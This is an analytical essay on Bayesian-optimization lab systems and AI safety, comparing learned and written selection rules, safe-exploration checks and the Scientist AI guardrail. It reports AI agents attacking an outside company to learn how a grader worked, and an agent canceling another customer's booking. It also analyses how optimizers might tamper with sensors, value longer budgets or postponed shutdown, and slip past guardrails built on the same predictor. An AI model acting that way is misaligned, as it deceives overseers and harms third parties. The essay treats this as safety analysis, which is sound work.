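The rule concerns only how a system trains. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, deals with what a system does when it runs.

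A direct optimizer searches for an answer to each new problem as it arises, like a chess program that explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems and then maps a new problem straight to an answer. A chess program of this kind would need to be trained on millions of games, while the searching program needs only the rules and enough computing power.

Most of the designs here combine amortization with search. PFNs4BO amortizes the prediction but searches directly for the next trial. NAP and IQS-BO also amortize the choice, so they only have to take the highest score from a finite list. FIBO doesn't need the list. The design that most clearly passes the training rule is therefore the one that searches most when it runs.

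Conjecture argues that direct and amortized optimizers have different safety properties. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways that look nothing like its past behavior. An amortized optimizer is limited by its training data and by how well it generalizes, so its behavior should stay closer to what people have already seen. The post offers no experiments to support this. In Bayesian optimization, the danger of direct search also depends on what people let the program search. A search over four metal proportions and a gas flow has little room for harmful surprises, far less than a search over all possible laboratory protocols.

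The distinction weakens the case against simulated reward. When NAP runs, it does not calculate a reward or search for ways to increase it. According to Conjecture, such a policy repeats and generalizes behavior that earned reward in training. It may do so where its developers don't want it to, but that is a failure of generalization that better training data could reduce.

But an amortized network might still develop an inner optimizer that searches for its answers. Conjecture considers this difficult for a network with a fixed number of computation steps, and easier for a system that can store information at one step and use it at the next. The past trials in a campaign provide a limited form of this storage, because a policy can choose a trial now for what it will learn from the result later. Conjecture also treats step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of planning.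 The optimizers here use a single pass per choice, whereas a language model that reasons at length before proposing an experiment can search as it reasons, even if its developers trained it only to predict.

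## What a fixed rule does with a learned predictor

In every Bayesian optimization loop, the code that picks the highest-scoring trial and sends it to the laboratory is an optimizer, even though it sits outside the network. This is the basis of an objection to seeking safety through prediction, which holds that a predictor combined with a maximizer already acts toward an aim, regardless of who wrote the selection rule.

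### The loop as a textbook agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* summarizes the standard account of a rational agent in decision theory. Such an agent acts as though it has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as numerical utilities. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A Bayesian optimization loop fits this account closely. The surrogate supplies the probabilities, and the acquisition function supplies the utilities, since Yu and colleagues derive acquisition functions from the principle of maximizing expected utility. The program then takes the trial with the highest score. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the utilities or which parts were trained. By this standard, a prior-fitted network with expected improvement is an agent, and keeping the network predictive only moves the goal into the acquisition function.

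*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly accepts that a program can pursue a goal with a language model trained only on human text, by putting the goal into the model's input at every step and carrying out whatever the model writes.

Bengio and colleagues concede the same about their own design in Remark 3.40. The scaffold may call an untrusted agent as well as a guardrail, so the whole system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not". An optimization loop becomes goal-directed without a second model, as soon as the program takes a maximum.

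The objection appeared earlier in the debate about oracle AI, a powerful system that only answers questions. Its answers affect the world because people act on them, so some researchers treat an oracle as an agent that acts indirectly. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier work on oracles assumed that a superintelligence already existed and tried to contain it, whereas they want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

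There is a similar debate about tool AI, software that works out a good plan and shows it to people instead of carrying it out. Critics argue that the plan already comes from a search for the highest score. A chemist who runs every suggested recipe without asking why slows the process down and contributes little judgment.

### What a written rule changes

Defenders of the split between a learned predictor and a fixed rule can accept that the loop has an aim and still care where that aim is and how it was set. No training process shaped a formula such as expected improvement, and people can change it even halfway through a campaign. To search for the lowest yield instead of the highest, an engineer changes a sign and keeps the same network. In NAP, the policy that Maraval and colleagues trained with reward, the same change would require a new training run.

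Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into Requirement 5.19, under which every selection the scaffold makes outside the Predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as calibration on the training data, fixed sets of tests and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Their guardrail deliberately responds to consequences. They see no conflict with consequence-invariant training, because the guardrail applies an external criterion that people wrote down.

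Expected improvement is explicit enough to meet this requirement. However, the examples Bengio and colleagues give all concern accuracy or safety, while expected improvement encodes a preference for one state of the world, a high yield, over another. They call the requirement sufficient for their analysis and leave the rules for more capable scaffolds to future work.

The reply is convincing about where the aim came from. Unlike a fixed formula, a network can acquire an aim during training that its designers did not intend and may not notice.

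The reply is weaker on what the system will do. A reader can see from the formula for expected improvement that the program will choose the input with the largest predicted gain. But which input that is depends on the network's predictions at thousands or millions of inputs, including any wrong predictions.

### Why the maximum finds the errors

Suppose 1,000 recipes are equally good, and the surrogate's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. A chemist who checked 50 recipes at random would find no clear bias in the surrogate's predictions.

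A program that takes the highest prediction does not check at random. Since the recipes are equally good, it takes the one with the largest positive error. The expected maximum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_{1000})\big] \approx 3.24,$$

so the winner looks about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The overestimate would be about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 recipes and about 4.9 with a million, so it grows slowly as the search becomes more thorough. In practice, similar recipes tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 recipes behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

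The problem is smaller when the recipes really do differ in quality. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner looks 4.6 standard deviations above average and about half of that lead is real, so the search has still found an excellent recipe.

An exact Bayesian predictor with the right prior would avoid the bias. In this example, it would halve every apparent lead and predict 2.3 for the winner, which is correct on average even after the program has picked the highest value. Scientist AI has a Bayesian design partly for this reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a model trained by maximum likelihood is sometimes overconfident, and that optimizing a policy against it can lead to "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

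But real networks only approximate the Bayesian answer. Hülskamp and colleagues found that prior-fitted networks come very close to it on average but deviate more in situations that are rare under the prior. A maximizer can end up in those situations if the network's errors there are optimistic.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee about overconfidence has a similar gap. Under their assumptions, more computing power reduces the share of queries on which the Predictor is nearly certain and the true posterior is not. They measure this share over the queries the deployed system receives, and acknowledge that rare overconfident answers can remain after any finite amount of training.

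Suppose the Predictor wrongly gives one plan in a million a near-certain forecast of success. A person who asks about 1,000 plans has a 0.1 percent chance of including one of these. A program that scores ten million plans will include about ten, and they will rank at or near the top. The Predictor avoids this error on 99.9999 percent of plans, but the plan the program selects is probably one of the exceptions.

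Learned selectors such as IQS-BO and NAP have the same weakness. They also end by taking the top candidate, and taking the maximum favors candidates that their networks score too highly, whatever formula produces the scores.

Sampling reduces the effect. If the program picked among the 1,000 equal recipes with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, it would overestimate its choice by about 1 standard deviation on average instead of 3.2. The experiment generator proposed for Scientist AI also samples instead of always taking the top score, so it should be less prone to this problem.

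### Evidence from optimization without new trials

In offline model-based optimization, researchers cannot run the new trials that would expose such errors, usually because each one costs too much. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes how they instead fit a surrogate to a fixed dataset, then search the surrogate for inputs that should score well.

According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the key difficulty is that the data may barely cover the region with the best true values, and optimizing the surrogate can push the search toward inputs unlike any in the data, where the surrogate is unreliable. *ROOT* (2025) says that surrogates often predict "erratically" on such inputs.

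The errors can also compound. Many methods use gradient search, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the surrogate predicts is uphill. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) explains that errors propagate as this search moves away from the data. Each wrong step leads to a point where the next direction is less reliable.

Suppose a chemist has measured yields between 100 and 200 degrees, and they rise steadily from 40 to 60 percent. A straight-line surrogate fits these points perfectly and predicts a yield of 90 percent at 350 degrees. If the product breaks down above 250 degrees, the true yield at 350 could be close to zero, so the surrogate could recommend a useless temperature despite fitting every measurement.

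Most remedies discourage high surrogate predictions far from the data. Others learn the reverse mapping, from a desired outcome to an input that might produce it. *ROOT* argues that the small amount of data still limits all of these methods, and draws extra training data from synthetic functions that resemble the unknown one. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* also trains on related functions, so that the surrogate keeps the patterns they share and filters out what is peculiar to any one of them. This resembles how a prior-fitted network trains.

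These papers give good reason to expect a maximizer to exploit a learned model, since a research area has formed around preventing it. They are weaker evidence of how much this would harm a Bayesian optimization loop. A basic offline surrogate predicts one value per input, with no uncertainty estimate. A Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data, which limits false peaks unless that mean is too high.

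### What further trials correct

In a live campaign, the program tests the top-ranked recipe. In the example with 1,000 equal recipes, the first trial shows that this recipe is ordinary. The surrogate lowers its prediction for that recipe, and the program moves on to the next overrated one.

The surrogate overestimates about 23 of the 1,000 recipes by at least two standard deviations. If these errors were independent, the loop would need about 23 trials to correct them. Most surrogates make similar predictions for similar recipes, so one disappointing result also lowers the predictions for its neighbors, and the loop usually needs fewer trials.

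The Zurich catalyst search shows why the test matters. When its suggestions reached the upper limit on gas flow, the surrogate might have been extrapolating a trend that would not continue, like the straight line in the temperature example. The researchers raised the limit and ran the trials, and the higher flow was better. An offline optimizer could have made the same recommendation, but it would have had no way to check whether the trend continued.

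Underestimates can last much longer than overestimates, since a rule that always picks the highest prediction may never test a recipe whose predicted value is too low. An uncertainty bonus helps only if the surrogate assigns that recipe high uncertainty.

More trials also do not correct a measurement that differs from what people want. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated laboratory that cleaned wastewater containing a dye. It measured transmittance, the share of light that passes through the water, and raised it from 82 to 99.7 percent. The team calculated that this meant 98.5 percent less dye. The calculation is sound for the dye, but transmittance alone cannot reveal a colorless, toxic by-product. More trials would improve the surrogate's predictions of transmittance, but not its ability to predict whether the water is safe.

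Some errors are too dangerous to correct by experiment. If a surrogate underrates the chance that a mixture will explode, the loop corrects the estimate only after causing an explosion. Experimental results also never change the selection rule, so if the rule rewards the wrong outcome, better predictions make the campaign more efficient at reaching it.

### A written rule can plan ahead

The usual written rules look one trial ahead, but this is a matter of convenience. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, extend expected improvement to several trials. With $t$ trials left, the value of trying input $x$ is

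$$v_t(x \mid D) = v_1(x \mid D) + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{x'} v_{t-1}\big(x' \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)\Big].$$

Here $v_1$ is ordinary expected improvement and $y$ is the result of trying $x$. The second term is the value of the best continuation after observing $y$, averaged over $y$.

The chemist's problem from the earlier sections shows the difference. Recipe S certainly gains 2 points, one of ten other recipes gains 10, and recipe P gains nothing but reveals which of the ten is good. With two trials left, the values are:

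| First trial | Immediate gain | Average gain from the best second trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe S | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| One of the ten | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Recipe P | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The formula therefore selects P, and nobody had to train it to take the remaining budget into account.

Planning several trials ahead takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues approximate the average by drawing possible results from the Gaussian process, updating the process as if each result had occurred, and choosing a next trial for each case. The cases branch at every stage, so with ten possible results each time, planning four trials ahead requires 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 decisions.

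Solving these one inside another would be very slow, so the method optimizes them all together. The first decision in the tree becomes the next real trial. Jiang and colleagues also reuse parts of earlier calculations to update the Gaussian process, which made updates up to 16 times faster in their tests. They consider the method practical for fewer than five steps.

In tests, looking ahead up to four steps gave significantly better optimization than ordinary expected improvement on a range of benchmarks, with competitive computing time. Two versions that need less computation also did surprisingly well. One follows only a few possible futures, sometimes just one. The other assumes that the program will choose all the remaining trials together after the next result, which underestimates the value of adapting to each result.

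By contrast, IQS-BO learns how to choose the next trial but looks only one trial ahead, so a hand-written formula can look further ahead than a trained selector. Geminiani and Klein list a version that accounts for the remaining budget as future work.

Planning is not always worth the computation. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system decides which measurement to take next before it makes a prediction. The paper defines a short-sighted policy by how far ahead it plans at each decision, not by how many measurements it takes. Short-sighted choices can be close to optimal when each measurement adds a separate benefit, or when the best next choice depends little on later observations. Planning helps when a measurement has little value alone but makes a later one useful, as with recipe P.

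The planning horizon also matters for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists a short horizon among the ways to keep an agent from forming complex and dangerous plans. By this measure, the readable multi-step formula is more worrying than the opaque IQS-BO network.

The formula selects recipe P only because of what P makes possible later. In a catalyst laboratory, such a recipe is a useful diagnostic test. If the available actions also included obtaining a larger budget or postponing the end of the campaign, the same equation would assign value to those actions for the same reason, even though an engineer reading it would find no term for budgets or shutdowns.

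### Three separate properties

Debates about learned selection often conflate how the selection rule was obtained, how far ahead it looks, and how wide a range of choices it has, though these can vary independently.

| System | Selection rule | Looks ahead | Can choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFNs4BO with expected improvement | Written | One trial | Settings within fixed limits |
| Multi-step expected improvement | Written | Up to four trials in tests | Settings within fixed limits |
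| IQS-BO | Learned | One trial | A list of candidates within fixed limits |
| NAP | Learned | A whole campaign | A list of candidates |
| Scientist AI's experiment generator | Learned | One experiment | Experiments too numerous to list |
| A program that takes a language model's best-scoring plan | Written | As far as the plan does | Any plan the model can write |

The last row is the hardest case for anyone who relies on the written rule. Each option on the rule's list is a plan that may run for months, and the planning happens before the rule applies. The rule looks readable and short-sighted because it takes one line and makes a single choice, but reading it reveals almost nothing about what the system might do.

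The laboratory that Chen and colleagues built has an open-ended part and a narrow part. The open-ended part is a planning agent based on a language model, which searches the literature, retrieves records of past experiments and writes the procedure. The narrow part is a Bayesian optimizer, which then proposes the settings. In the wastewater test, the optimizer searched a space of more than 200 million possible conditions in 15 rounds without human intervention, but all of them were settings for the same kind of experiment.

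The planning agent has a wider range of choices because it decides what the experiment consists of. Chen and colleagues call the system's self-improvement "open-ended" and intend it for research where people may not know the criteria for success in advance. They also define the optimizer's objective over both the settings and the workflow, and allow for optimizing the two together. The same acquisition function could then go from choosing a temperature to choosing a procedure without any change to its formula, which would greatly change the effects it can have.

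### Why a bounded box limits harm

Let $X$ be the set of permitted settings and $h(x)$ the harm that a trial at $x$ would cause. Whatever policy picks the trial,

$$h(x_{\text{chosen}}) \le \max_{x \in X} h(x).$$

If every setting in the box is acceptable, then any setting chosen from it is acceptable, whether the choice comes from a written formula, a policy trained by reward or a policy trained to cause damage. If harms add up, the total harm over a campaign of $T$ trials is at most $T$ times the harm of the worst single trial.

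The box restricts a system's ways to act, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists as one of the three ingredients of dangerous agency. The paper suggests that developers could confine a narrow agent to a domain such as a robotic drug-discovery apparatus, but warns that narrow systems might still collude with one another.

For today's optimizers, limiting what the optimizer can set therefore does more for safety than separating the predictor from the rule. A learned selector that can only set three temperatures and a flow rate has no way to deceive anyone. Even a perfectly predictive network gives no such protection if the program around it can carry out any instruction.

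How useful the inequality is depends on how well people choose the box. They must judge the settings in combination, since a temperature and a pressure can each be safe alone but dangerous together. A box that is narrow in form can also contain terrible options. For example, a list of molecules in a fixed format may include poisons, and the record of which molecule scored highest can do harm after the campaign ends.

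Search bounds can change too. Raising the gas-flow limit at Zurich made chemical sense, but changing a safety limit needs a justification that doesn't depend on how promising the region beyond it looks.

### When an experiment can change its own measurement

A system that can propose open-ended experiments, rather than choose from a list of temperatures, might choose an action that interferes with the source of its information, even if its predictor is accurate. Suppose the record is 1.0, and the surrogate predicts a sensor reading of 1.1 for a new recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The recipe's expected improvement is about 0.11. Now add an action that adjusts the sensor so that it reads 1.5 whatever is in the reactor. An accurate predictor forecasts a reading of 1.5, so the action has an expected improvement of 0.5, and the program selects it. The program applies the formula correctly,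 but the formula scores the sensor reading, and the chemist cares about the yield.

A rule that seeks information is harder to exploit in this way. In the earlier example, the experiment should yield 0.53 bits when the two theories are equally likely. If the system rigs the instrument to report success every time and the predictor takes this into account, both theories predict the same reading, and the expected information gain falls to zero. If the predictor doesn't take the rigging into account, the false reading will count as evidence.

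The information-seeking rule has a different weakness because it ignores how the system obtains information. If another laboratory's confidential files would settle the question, breaking into them scores a full bit, almost twice as much as the honest experiment. An unethical trial on people that would settle it scores the same. Neither action corrupts data, so a check for false readings would miss both. Only a limit on permitted actions or a guardrail on proposed experiments would catch them.

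Agents that can take open-ended actions have already targeted the systems that judge them. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked an outside company, mainly to learn how an automated grader worked and make their answers look legitimate. In a more ordinary case, a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it canceled another customer's place.

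These incidents show that such actions occur in practice, but not which property is responsible. The agents were language models with open-ended actions and several steps to plan over. Lu and Bengio also contrast Scientist AI with current frontier models, whose training rewards them for the effects of their outputs. A Bayesian optimizer choosing from a list of temperatures has none of these features, but a predictor joined to a written rule could have open-ended actions and several steps to plan over.

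*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves tampering out of the experiment's scope. It also proposes to treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the AI evaluates experiments, so a plan to alter its own code would bring no predicted benefit. This should remove one motive for tampering, though a plan could still damage an instrument as a side effect.

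Tampering is easy to exclude when the choices are temperatures, because no temperature setting alters the sensor. When the experiments are open-ended, someone has to define tampering in words, and the right definition isn't obvious. For example, recalibrating a sensor before a trial is good practice if the sensor has drifted, but it is fraud if the sensor has not drifted.

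## What can be checked and blocked in each design

A safety case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For an automated laboratory, the evidence includes measurements that could have proved the system's outputs wrong and safeguards that stop harmful trials before they run. Designs that learn only the predictor are clearly easier to test with such measurements. Their advantage on safeguards is smaller, because the same safeguard can block harmful trials chosen by almost any selector.

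### Checking forecasts against results

Before each trial, a surrogate predicts a probability distribution for the outcome, which can then be checked against the result. Over many trials, the results show whether the surrogate is calibrated, which Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, consider the ideal for Bayesian optimization. The surrogate's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside its prediction intervals.

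Testing a surrogate's calibration needs no extra experiments. In a campaign of 50 trials, a calibrated surrogate's 90 percent intervals would contain about 45 of the results. They would contain 39 or fewer less than 1 percent of the time, so a laboratory that counted only 39 would have good reason to distrust its surrogate.

Rare events are much harder to check. If none of the 50 trials causes an explosion, the chance of an explosion could still be almost 6 percent per trial, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without an explosion. It therefore helps to forecast a warning sign that can be measured in every trial, such as pressure.

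### Coverage on the trials an optimizer picks

A surrogate's intervals can have good average coverage and still miss the true values on the trials a program selects. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good recipes, the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. If the surrogate reports that error size correctly, its 95 percent intervals contain the true value for about 950 recipes. But the 25 or so recipes with the highest predictions all have errors above 1.96, so their intervals all miss. A chemist who checked recipes at random would still measure about 95 percent coverage, even though a program that tried the highest predictions first would start with the recipes whose intervals miss.

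An exact Bayesian surrogate with the right prior would avoid poor coverage on picked trials, just as it avoids the optimizer's curse. Poor coverage on these trials is therefore a sign that the prior or the network's approximation is wrong.

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, measured the gap on two test functions with 20 inputs. The starting data came from one part of the search space, and they chose trials by upper confidence bound. An ordinary Gaussian process had reasonable-looking coverage on random held-out data, but its coverage varied wildly on the trials the optimizer picked. A popular method that keeps the search near the best point so far had the same problem. The cause is feedback covariate shift. An optimizer looks for inputs better than any in the data, so its picks don't resemble the data.

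TabPFN's coverage of about 95 percent is an average that Rogers and Ponnada took over many search spaces, so it may not hold for the points the program itself picks.

Stanton and colleagues address this with conformal prediction, which uses the surrogate's fit to past results to decide which outcomes are plausible. For a new input, the program guesses an outcome, adds it to the data and ranks all the points by how well the updated model fits them. With 19 past trials and a target coverage of 90 percent, the guess is plausible unless it is among the two worst-fitting of the 20 points. The program repeats this for many guesses, and the plausible ones form the prediction set. To correct for the shift, it gives more weight to past trials in regions that the optimizer favors.

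In the tests, coverage on the optimizer's picks stayed close to the target, and the search was about as efficient as with ordinary methods. However, the formal guarantee assumes independent starting data, which an optimization loop does not produce, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for their method is therefore experimental.

Other researchers correct the intervals while a campaign runs. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) does this in a search for neural network designs, where a reinforcement learning policy, as it trains, keeps changing which designs the predictor evaluates. It uses feedback control to widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after hits. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) adjusts the intervals separately in different parts of the search space and proves that they are calibrated in the long run.

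It is less clear whether recalibration improves the search itself. In *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), recalibration lowered the best value found on a ten-input minimization problem from 14.6 to 10.9, averaged over five runs. But Rogers and Ponnada cite a 2023 study by Foldager and colleagues in which it did not improve regret. For a safety case, the bigger limitation is that these methods control averages, so intervals with 95 percent long-run coverage can still miss on the one trial that ruptures a reactor.

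### What a learned policy leaves to check

NAP, the policy that Maraval and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, returns a score for each candidate, and no single measurement can prove a score wrong. If a trial gives a poor result, the policy may have made a mistake, taken a sensible risk or gathered information for later. Researchers therefore judge policies by their regret over whole campaigns, which they can compute only on test problems and recorded data. In a live campaign of 50 trials, they can check 50 of a surrogate's forecasts but get only one final result for judging a policy.

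NAP also has a prediction head, an output that forecasts results, because training on forecasts helped it learn. Engineers can check these forecasts as they would a surrogate's. Accurate forecasts show that the network has extracted useful information from the data, but its scores may not use that information in the way a person would expect.

In the chemist's problem, a policy that picks recipe P for the information it gives would correctly forecast no gain from P, but so would a policy that picks P because of a fault in its scoring. An engineer could test for the fault by setting the remaining budget to one trial, which makes P worthless, and checking whether the choice changes. But such tests only cover situations that someone thinks to try. With expected improvement, anyone can recompute the score from the forecast.

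IQS-BO is easier to check because it outputs the probability that each candidate is the best of its set. On synthetic functions, candidates to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should be the best of their set about 30 percent of the time. In a laboratory, the same check would require testing every candidate in a set, which can contain hundreds.

A less demanding check uses pairs. If the network gives A a probability of 0.65 of beating B, the laboratory can test both and record the winner, although measurement noise will sometimes reverse the result. It takes about 40 such pairs, or 80 trials, to distinguish a true win rate of 65 percent from one of 50 percent.

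| Design | Output before a trial | What the result of that trial tests |
|---|---|---|
| PFN with expected improvement | A distribution for the outcome, and a score that anyone can recompute | The distribution |
| FIBO | A distribution for the location of the optimum | Very little, because the optimum is still unknown |
| IQS-BO | The probability that each candidate is the best | Very little, unless the laboratory also tests the other candidates |
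| NAP | A score for each candidate, and a forecast from a separate head | The forecast, but not the score |

### Rules that keep trials safe

The simplest way to discourage harmful trials is to include the limits in the acquisition function. Constrained expected improvement does this by multiplying a trial's expected improvement by its probability of staying within the limits. Suppose a hot recipe has an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 40 percent chance of staying under the pressure limit, while a mild recipe has an expected improvement of 0.15 and is almost certainly safe. The hot recipe scores 0.20 and the mild one about 0.15, so the program runs the hot recipe, which has a 60 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

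Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) that such rules are designed to find a safe final answer but allow unsafe trials during the search. This is fine if a violation only wastes a simulation.

A stricter rule excludes every candidate whose chance of a violation is above a tolerance $\gamma$, often 5 percent. It would exclude the hot recipe. But the tolerance applies to each trial, so 50 independent trials, each with a 5 percent chance of a violation, would produce at least one violation 92 percent of the time.

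SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, aims for safety over a whole campaign. Every trial must have a value $f(x)$ of at least a threshold $h$. The program starts from inputs that people know are safe and repeats four steps:

1. A Gaussian process gives each input a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound on its value.
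2. An untested input $x'$ joins the safe set if some input $x$ already in the set satisfies
$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$
where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the function can change.
3. The program finds the safe inputs that might be the best, and those that might reveal new safe inputs.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

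With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and after enough trials SafeOpt finds an input whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can safely reach. A better input may exist beyond an unsafe region, but SafeOpt will not find it. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes the tilt of mobile network antennas, uses experience from other antennas to choose the starting set but still has this limitation.

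The guarantee requires bounded measurement noise, safe starting inputs, a known $L$, and a known bound $B$ on the function's norm, a measure of how large and irregular the function is from the kernel's point of view. The bound on the norm is the hardest to supply. The program sets its bounds at $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ (unrelated to the tolerance) measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about the function. Even with $\gamma_t = 1$, ten trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds lie more than 200 standard deviations from the prediction, which could rule out nearly every new trial.

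Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb instead, which void the guarantee. Newer formulas give much tighter bounds but still need the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that no known method derives a bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge, and that an invalid bound led to significant safety violations in experiments. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data, because a guess that is too low can lead to unsafe trials and one that is too high can stop the search early.

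Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety check. The check starts from a measured value, subtracts a fixed allowance for noise, then subtracts $L$ times the distance to the new input. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the inputs that pass. As long as $L$ and the noise allowance are right, an error in the surrogate can make the search less efficient but cannot make a trial unsafe.

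### One blocked experiment

Turchetta and colleagues propose GoOSE, a separate safety check that works with any selector. For example, a team runs a reactor that must stay below 10 bar, so the safety margin is 10 bar minus the peak pressure. The team knows that 150 degrees is safe, believes that the margin changes by at most 0.1 bar per degree, and allows temperatures in steps of 10 degrees. The selector proposes 220 degrees, where the surrogate predicts the highest yield.

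1. A trial at 150 degrees puts the margin between 3.8 and 4.2 bar. In the worst case, the margin at 180 degrees is 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8 bar, so the program may try 180. At 220 degrees, the worst case is −3.2 bar, so that trial has to wait.
2. The program tests 180 degrees, the permitted temperature closest to the proposal, and finds a margin between 1.8 and 2.2 bar. This permits 190 degrees but not 200.
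3. A trial at 190 degrees puts the margin between 0.9 and 1.3 bar. The worst case at 200 degrees is now −0.1 bar.
4. The program checks whether more measurements could ever permit 200 degrees. It takes the upper bound of 1.3, subtracts 1.0 for the distance and 0.4 for the accuracy that the team set for the margin, and gets −0.1. It therefore rules out 200 degrees and everything above it, and asks the selector for another proposal.

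The blocked trial might have been harmless, since the pressure could level off above 190 degrees. The check also depends on the assumed rate of change. If the team had set it at 0.09 bar per degree, which is consistent with these measurements, the program would have allowed a trial at 200 degrees. If the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar per degree above 190, that trial would exceed the limit by about 0.9 bar.

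The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal could block the trial at 220 degrees without intermediate experiments, by comparing the predicted harm with and without the trial. The decision would then depend entirely on those predictions.

### Policies trained to collect data safely

The alternative is to train the selector itself to avoid harm. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, trained a network to choose measurements that are both informative and safe. The training program draws pairs of random functions from Gaussian processes, one to learn about and one that gives a safety measurement, and the network runs a simulated campaign on each pair. Its objective is

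$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid \text{starting data}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max(\gamma, p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that trial $t$ is unsafe, given the earlier safety measurements. The first term is large when the results are hard to predict from one another, which makes them informative. The second rewards safe trials, but only up to a point. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a trial with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe adds 0.7, one with a 5 percent chance adds 3.0, and one with a 0.1 percent chance also adds 3.0. Without this floor, the safety term would outweigh exploration.

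More than 95 percent of the network's trials were safe on each of five tasks, and the network chose them 10 to 600 times faster than the other methods. On a fluid system with seven inputs, each choice took less than 0.1 seconds, against 8.4 seconds for the fastest Gaussian-process method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policy has no theoretical safety guarantee, but argue that the guarantees of older methods depend on assumptions that real applications rarely meet.

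They also tested the split design. A PFN or TabPFN predicted both the function of interest and the safety measurement, and a written rule excluded every candidate with more than a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. On two real-world datasets, this did about as well as Gaussian processes with the same rule. On two benchmark functions, it either learned the function badly or chose unsafe trials, so a readable safety rule still depends on accurate predictions.

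A trained policy has a different weakness. It returns only the next input, with no stated chance of harm that people could check beforehand. *Amortized Active Learning for Nonparametric Functions* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, also warns that the policy may choose bad data if a real function violates the training assumptions, which the user cannot know in advance. A policy that is safe 95 percent of the time is not good enough when one unsafe trial can injure someone.

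### One predictor for selection and checking

GoOSE works with any selector, so it can block harmful trials whether a written formula or a learned policy such as NAP or IQS-BO proposes them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise proposes using Scientist AI to screen the actions of untrusted agents.

Separating the predictor from the selection rule still makes auditing easier, because the same predictions can be used both to select trials and to check them. An auditor has one model to validate, and each trial's log can contain the predicted yield, the predicted pressure and the formula that combined them. After an accident, investigators could use the log to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the rule allowed too much risk.

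However, one wrong prediction can lead the selector to propose a dangerous trial and the check to approve it. Suppose 1 percent of proposals are dangerous and the check misses 1 percent of dangerous proposals. If the errors are independent, one proposal in 10,000 is both dangerous and approved. If the same wrong prediction causes both errors, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

In the reactor example, a runaway reaction might begin at 210 degrees, with no sign of it in the data from lower temperatures. The surrogate could then predict a high yield and a moderate pressure at 220 degrees. The selector would tend to choose that temperature for its predicted yield, and a pressure check that relied on the same surrogate would not block it.

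In Scientist AI, the Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. The safety bound that Bengio and colleagues prove allows for this, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, such as the runaway reaction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that another instance of Scientist AI could act as the guardrail, but an instance trained on the same data would have the same gaps.

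A separate check helps most when it relies on different information than the method it checks. LoSBO uses measured values instead of the surrogate's predictions, and a pressure relief valve works without any prediction.

### Can an outside check hold against a capable selector?

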